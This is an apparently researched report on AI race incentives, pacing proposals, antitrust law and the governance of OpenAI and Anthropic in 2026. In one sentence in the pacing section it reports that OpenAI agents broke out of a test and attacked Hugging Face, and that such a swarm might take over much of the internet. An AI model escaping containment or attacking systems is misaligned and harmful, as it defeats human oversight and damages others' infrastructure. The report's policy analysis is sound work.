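Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.10. A company that slows down alone from a level start gains no safety, because its rival pushes the frontier past the threshold anyway. A company with a small lead can gain a little by holding the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up, but this costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth, or 10% a year, because the rival is not slowing in return. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore not worthwhile until the risk passes 10% a year.

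Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning neither company can gain by switching on its own. The table assumes a 15% discount rate, and its last column covers hidden progress.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is stable | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 5.5% | 9.5 | 10 | Either | 1.0 year |
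| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Either | 4.7 years |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing | No limit |

At a risk of 7%, each company is worth a sixth less when both race than when both pace. Competition causes this loss, because a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Two companies can avoid the loss if each can see what the other is doing, paces as long as the other does, and races forever once the other starts racing.

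AI companies often use a model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which a rival sees nothing. A company that cheats on a pacing arrangement can race for the whole lag before the rival responds, and it keeps its lead. When the risk is 5.5%, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so a lag of little more than a year is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators working on site.

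Pacing also depends on safety not having fallen too far behind. Existing capabilities stay dangerous during a pause, so companies above the threshold have to wait, at risk and without growing, until safety catches up. At 7% a year, they would wait up to about 1.7 years. If safety needed longer, they would do better to keep racing. A pause can therefore come too late to interest the companies' owners, even though the danger is greater by then.

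Fudenberg and Koh point out that an actor that counted outsiders' losses would pace sooner. At a risk of 2% a year, racing is worth 14.3 times current profit to the owners, while pacing is worth only 10 times. A public-spirited owner who chose for both companies and counted the harm to everyone else would prefer pacing if a disaster did outsiders more damage than about 73 years of one company's current profit, which is a low threshold for a catastrophe. That owner should also count what customers gain from faster progress, which would raise the threshold.

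The type of investor can also matter if the risk grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. Impatient owners are then more willing to race, because they heavily discount the later years, when the risk is greatest. Venture investors, who have high discount rates, would therefore be harder to persuade to hold back than a pension fund. If the risk is constant, the discount rate does not affect the choice between racing and restraint.

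Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out disagreement about the risk, which may be the hardest part in practice. A company that puts the risk at 2% will race even if its rival is sure the risk is 7%, and neither can prove the other wrong before a disaster. Companies in the model can slow down, but they cannot spend money to make their products safer.

### Where competition makes products safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies spending on AI safety when one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Each business saves money by using the model but loses money when the model misbehaves. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot that may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider can pay for more safety training, which helps every agency, and each agency can pay for additional training of its own.

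Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. In an example calculated with Tsoy's profit formula, two agencies sell similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), and each has costs of 0.50 per unit sold, including accidents. If one agency cuts its costs to 0.45 through better safety training, its profit before paying for the training rises by 36% and its rival's falls by 13%. If both do so, each gains only 21%. Part of the gain from being safer is business taken from the other agency, so each has a reason to spend more than the two would agree to spend together.

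The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on safety because it bargains with each agency over the fee and gets only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Suppose that extra training would cost the provider $10 million and save the agencies $15 million. If the provider can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it loses $2.5 million on the training.

In Tsoy's model, a commercial monopoly may neglect safety without any race, while competing businesses overspend on it. For everyday defects, then, competition can improve safety and a monopoly can harm it, the reverse of what opponents of premise 3 would expect. Tsoy considers only errors of limited impact, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. An agency that runs an unsafe chatbot in this model bears the consequences of its mistakes, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's disaster the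 careful company fails along with the careless one and cannot profit from having been careful.

Tsoy also finds that a legal safety minimum raises spending by providers and businesses, but a strict minimum cuts their profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

### The pacing proposal of September 2026

The middle rows of the table above cover companies whose leaders would like to slow down but will not do so alone. AI companies described themselves in almost these terms in 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*.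 The statement refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Since then, AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

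The plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, as bank supervisors have in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists what those agreements might cover, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei thinks most feasible, to a speed limit on self-improving models.

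Within a day, the leaders of Anthropic's main rivals backed Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower frontier AI development. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction.

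Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, which puts it at little competitive disadvantage. It wanted others to share the limits on progress, though it did delay one training run on its own that November. A company in Fudenberg and Koh's model would behave the same way, because inspection makes cheating harder and a slowdown benefits the company only if its rival slows down too. But this makes the proposal weak evidence of restraint, if restraint means giving something up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

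Amodei blames a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", a phrase that doesn't separate profit from rivalry. Anthropic has tried to use rivalry to encourage restraint. In a second essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but doubts the wider strategy, because a company has to stay near the front of AI development to set an example there, and staying there pushes the others to go faster.

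### Critics who see a cartel

Other critics think the companies want protection from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would strangle young companies while Anthropic could easily afford them. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR, the non-profit that Amodei names as an example, gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

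This suspicion has an old economic argument behind it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit. Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives the critics some support. In the model, if the companies value the future enough, they can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. So even an agreement that both companies keep may serve their profits at the expense of safety.

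Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives drive the AI race and calls competition for customers and investors among a few unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed slowing down.

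A company's motive for proposing a slowdown matters less if the rules are good. A company that is ahead gains from a slowdown that preserves its lead, but the public may gain from it too. A fair test of a proposal is whether it would constrain the company that made it. Evaluators who can publish what they find, and a limit that applies to the leader first, would constrain Anthropic to some extent, while a licence that only a trillion-dollar company can afford would constrain it very little.

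### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, could make it illegal in the United States for rival AI companies to agree to slow down. Courts treat some restraints, including agreements between competitors simply to produce less, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court might put an agreement to slow AI development in the first category, in which case a safety argument would probably fail. Companies would face less legal risk if they agreed to do safety research together and each set its own timetable.

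Holland & Knight cite a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Opponents of premise 3 would make much the same argument as the engineers if they defended a pacing agreement in court.

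Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

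The plaintiffs still have to prove that a public essay and three public replies amount to an agreement. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported in October that SpaceXAI had tried to leave the case and move its part to private arbitration. In November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

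Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for one. By October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law alongside the Justice Department, called the request "moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under an earlier administration, was also sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement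 to slow the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary cooperation on safety or needs special protection.

Kanter's answer covers only part of what Amodei proposed. In 2014 the two agencies told companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, and an article on Mondaq calls this a good model for sharing AI vulnerabilities. The 2014 guidance does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Rivals can therefore share what they know about dangers, but they may break the law if they agree to delay development or release until they have dealt with those dangers.

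A government could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown itself, because companies would then not need to make an agreement with each other. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the ban would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none to train new ones.

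The White House chose a much weaker measure. On 29 September it brought together the heads of large technology companies to sign an accord on safety standards, internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. In the model, such an accord does not change the companies' situation, except that audits may help them see what their rivals are doing.

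### Whether rival states restrain themselves

In September 2026, governments were less willing than companies to slow down, which suggests that profit was not the main problem. Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, and the New Indian Express quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto compares the industry, which was afraid of AI, to Oppenheimer and the governments, which were not, to Truman.

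China had a particular reason to refuse, since Amodei also wanted to widen America's lead. A chief executive also risks little by calling for a slowdown that governments will probably reject. The episode still counts against premise 3, because neither government answers to shareholders and both gave rivalry as their reason for refusing.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China, with national advantage in place of profit. Military rivalry is closer to zero-sum than business is, so β is nearly as large as α. If α stays at 0.20 and β rises to 0.18, both states would be better off pacing at any risk above 1% a year, because neither would lose much from an equal slowdown. But a state that expects its rival to race would still race until the risk reached 10%. Rival states would therefore gain more from an agreement than rival companies would, and slowing down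 alone would be just as dangerous for them.

A different model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, is less hopeful. The New Indian Express describes its four factors: the gap between two players, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake. The more a player expects to gain from winning, the fewer situations in which any agreement makes sense. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world may therefore refuse terms that a company seeking a good return would accept.

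States have one advantage over companies because they can sign treaties without breaking competition law. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. AI training is also hard to detect, because a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions. A state may break a treaty when nobody can check its compliance, as the Soviet Union did by running a secret biological weapons programme after signing a ban on such weapons.

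### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also push a company to drop its self-imposed limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

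Amodei refused, and Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own and that AI could combine scattered personal data to enable a kind of surveillance lawmakers had not foreseen. The Pentagon replied that the law already limited what it could do, and that a supplier should not set further limits on the armed forces.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said respected similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined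 to suspend a related designation.

In this case, a company with investors held back, and a public body without investors punished it. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill from customers and recruits, but it put a large contract and its standing with the government at risk, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3. Competition did weaken the effect of the refusal, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier the same day, while a monopolist could have held out for longer.

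The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that if one company controlled the only capable model, its chief executive could overrule an elected government on defence. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might object to another company's. Congress could write such limits into law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

### Proposals for a single state project

Some people would remove rivalry between American companies by putting frontier AI under the state. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project so that America would be the first to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness*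 that the government would have to take charge before the end of the decade. Others have suggested an international laboratory, like the European particle physics centre CERN, to do the most dangerous work on behalf of all its members.

A single government project could stop with one decision, without a pact between companies or an antitrust waiver. It could also protect its models better against theft, and Aschenbrenner argued that a secure lead over China would give the United States time to deal with safety. A government also has more reason than a company to consider harm to its citizens, because those citizens vote.

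The strength of that last argument depends on how much citizens know. Voters would not see a secret project's mistakes. An official who expects to escape blame may be more willing to take a risk than a company's owners would be, as the earlier release example showed.

Centralising could also speed up development. If three companies with equal computing power merged into one project, it could train a model with three times the computing power any of them had before. Rivals abroad would respond. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American crash programme would alarm China and might provoke it to sabotage the programme's data centres. They hoped the threat of sabotage would deter each country from trying to dominate the other through AI.

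Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), worry most that a single project would concentrate power. When there are several companies, customers can leave, employees can move to a competitor, and each company has reason to expose the others' failings. Whoever controlled the only project would face none of these checks, and might also use the technology to escape elections and courts. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralising would slow the international race, and on balance they oppose it.

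The amount of safety a national project could provide depends on its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety advances at half of full speed, a leader that is one year of full-speed progress ahead can keep to the threshold for two years before a racing rival catches up. Doing so would use up the lead, but the commission that advised Congress had asked for a project that would win.

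## Company structures and laws meant to protect restraint

If private companies keep building frontier AI, restraint has to come from the people who control those companies or from the law. Premise 4 is that neither special company structures nor existing laws repair the harm that commercial funding does. A company can write almost anything into its founding documents, so the best way to judge a safeguard is by who holds the power, what they can stop, who can remove them, and whether they have ever used that power.

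### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with no shareholders, but its founders already wanted to surpass Google, then the leader in AI. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that evidence at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed this aim, as well as the many ways OpenAI had considered raising money for computing power, including a cryptocurrency.

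In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. The subsidiary could take money from investors, but it capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap probably did little to slow the company down. Venture funds consider a tenfold return a major success, so investors had nearly as much reason to want fast growth with the cap as without it.

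The board's power mattered more. The directors of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the subsidiary, owed investors no duty to increase profits and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He returned five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

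Formally, only the directors could remove a director, but staff and investors forced directors out by threatening to take the company's value elsewhere. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. If the board had refused to give in, much the same people could have continued much the same work without a non-profit overseeing them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's board was trying to restrain anything. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of an academic paper by its authors, says the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that neither product safety nor the pace of development was the cause. If the firm is right, nobody has yet seen an AI company's board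 try to stop a dangerous model against the wishes of its staff. A board that tried would need the cooperation of employees who own shares, which OpenAI's board did not have.

The paper calls directors like these "self-appointed mission guardians", because they can override investors and nobody elects them. It argues that guardians can defeat their own purpose by doing too much, whereas critics usually worry that they will give in to commercial pressure. Its main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed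 to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors had helped secure the sales they wanted to end.

Two failures are not much evidence for a general rule. The paper also counts harm to investors as part of the failure, though meaningful restraint would cost investors something. But it identifies a real difficulty in choosing guardians. Owning shares in the company gives them a reason to give way, but without shares they may have little reason to act carefully, or at all.

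### The conditions of October 2025

At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have taken control away from the non-profit. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. By May OpenAI had agreed to keep the non-profit in control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. American states supervise charities, so the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had a say.

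They let a revised plan go ahead that October. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It now has ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

The two states obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of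 the safety committee, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board. This requirement is modest because every other director can sit on both boards and so supervise their own decisions.

The most unusual concession, in the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission" and ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable purpose.

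The rule excludes profit from these decisions, but not rivalry with other developers. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director who believes the world will be safer if OpenAI builds it first can vote for a hasty release based on the mission alone.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The non-profit did once try to replace the chief executive, but the result supports Weissman's point. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may still use its power effectively in private, but outsiders cannot count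 that as evidence.

The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's share price. In May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, so a 26% stake would have been worth about $220 billion. If the foundation delays a product and the share price falls, the foundation has less to give away. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) says OpenAI did not respond when the outlet asked what safeguards would keep the foundation independent.

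The conditions may not last, either. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, the company may well ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in February 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the non-profit, remove both men and undo the restructuring. In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury decided in about 90 minutes that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

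Musk said he would appeal and complained that the court had never ruled on the merits, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He is right that it did not, so the case leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had made the non-profit very rich. But a charity can grow rich from an activity it was set up to restrain. Musk was also an awkward plaintiff, because he owned a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had once pushed for a for-profit company himself and tried to take control of it. Members of the public usually cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose, so unless Musk wins his appeal, enforcement is mainly up to the two attorneys general who made the agreement.

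### What public benefit law lets people enforce

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

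In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum. Gadinis says the directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused.

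In the release example from earlier in the report, waiting for more tests would cost the owners about $4 billion net and spare other people $18 billion of expected harm. Directors of an ordinary company would have to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. Courts usually accept such explanations, but on these figures the delay would lose shareholders money. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly say that they waited to protect the public. They can also release at once if they have weighed the harm and still think that release strikes the right balance. If OpenAI's directors treated the matter as a safety decision, they would have to disregard the $4 billion.

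So the law mainly permits restraint, and it offers little to anyone who thinks the directors have chosen badly. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though the directors are also supposed to consider neighbours, customers and victims of an accident. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

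Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake costs $20 billion, while a well-funded campaign group could afford a $2 million stake. But winning would still be hard. A court will accept a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment could have approved it. The company has to report to shareholders on its public benefit only every two years, and it can choose how to measure its success. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can end its public benefit status, unless its charter requires more than that.

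Few listed companies are public benefit corporations. La Nación's examples include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, neither of which has had to choose between making a profit and preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic considered the form insufficient because it lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public, so it added a trust to provide that accountability.

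### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had written most of the charter. To address investor pressure, they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's outside lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the directors over time.

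Weeks after that article, Altman lost his job and got it back. Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend asking whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel told them it couldn't. A spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had all its powers. At the time, the trust chose one of the five directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor Anthropic had consulted about the design, still thought a similar crisis was possible.

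The trustees' lack of direct power over managers reassured investors, but it also makes the trust a weaker safeguard. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the 2026 share prospectus left the arrangement unchanged. The trustees can elect and remove directors, but they cannot stop a release or dismiss Amodei themselves and must rely on the directors to act.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* says the trust appoints four of the seven directors, but La Nación, drawing on the prospectus, reports that it elects only three by itself. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have most of the votes in that election. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

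If the trustees wanted to hold back a model that the founders wanted to release, they could replace their three directors with people who agreed, but they would still be one vote short of a majority. The decision would rest with the seventh director, whom they could not remove without the founders' help. Gadinis also warns that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

Nasdaq usually requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts any company in which one party can elect most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualified for the exemption because of the trust, and used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's formal power over the board has therefore helped give Amodei, a founder, a say over the trust's own nominee.

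The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but it has not publicly removed one. The trustees pick their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Based on the prospectus, thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of the head of a drug company and a former White House official.

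### The founders' vote and the listing

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and control is spread across three of them:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| F | A company that the founders own | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors |
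| E | Employees other than founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* says the majority prevails. Any four founders can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote, even if the other three and all outside investors disagree.

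If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then hold the most power in the company, and the board would move to staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover. But the founders are unlikely to leave soon, and the most dangerous decisions may come before they do. thezvi expects them to still be in charge when AI becomes far more capable.

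The trust can be dissolved, and the rules for doing so have moved in the founders' favour. In June 2026 Fortune described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the trust. The paper on mission guardians treats that switch as a sensible protection against a repeat of OpenAI's crisis. By the time of the listing, NPR reported, ending the trust required all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. This protects restraint from outside investors, who can no longer end the trust alone. Any one founder can also block the move, but if all seven agree, they need only find enough votes among the other shareholders.

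Those votes could come from the staff. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". thezvi reaches the same conclusion from the share classes, and adds that employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. That may favour the employees who care most about the mission. But a fall in the share price also shrinks their gifts to charity, as well as the founders' promised gifts of 80% of their wealth.

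Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. The flotation also gave employees' shares a daily market price, and NPR puts their combined holdings at about $232 billion. Tallarita expects the share price to move whenever Anthropic puts safety ahead of earnings, and expects investors to put pressure on the company as a result.

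Gadinis is more hopeful about the extra disclosure and questioning that a listed company faces, which he thinks could do as much as anything in Anthropic's structure to keep it honest. He also credits the agreement between the trust and the founders with helping to delay wider release of the Mythos model, but points out that Anthropic then believed it was ahead of its rivals. Restraint would be harder for a company that had fallen behind.

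Amodei answered such doubts on the day of the listing by promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. No outsider could force him to keep that promise, but the prospectus makes it easier to keep. It includes a warning to buyers that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term, so shareholders who lose money because of a delay will find it hard to claim that they were not warned.

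Anthropic's structure protects its managers from investors, which is part of what critics said could not be done, but it does much less to protect the public from the managers. The founders have the votes either to hold back a model for a year or to release it. The L.A. Times says nobody knows what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their commitment to safety, and calls this one of the "murkier aspects" of the arrangement. That question may never arise if the founders stay as careful as they say they are.

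### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can tell the public what is happening inside a company, which neither a trust nor a public benefit charter guarantees. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from the non-profit METR the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four groups, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

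METR has already published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. In an assessment that November, METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI tools were helping the company's own researchers, and found no clear bottleneck ahead. A rival could learn a good deal from this about whether Anthropic was slowing down. Such knowledge makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

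AI evaluators have less power than the bank supervisors Amodei compares them with. A bank cannot send its supervisors away, and they report to an authority that can restrict its business. AI evaluators are invited by agreement with the company and have no power to stop anything. If they found that a model was dangerous and the company went ahead, their best option would be to make the finding public. This might work well against a listed company whose customers worry about safety, but less well if the danger was disputed or if publishing the details would help someone misuse the model.

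### State and European laws

American states began to regulate frontier developers before Congress did. Their laws and the European Union's AI Act cover some of the same ground:

| Law | Start | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
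| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers from August 2026 | Officials can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers |

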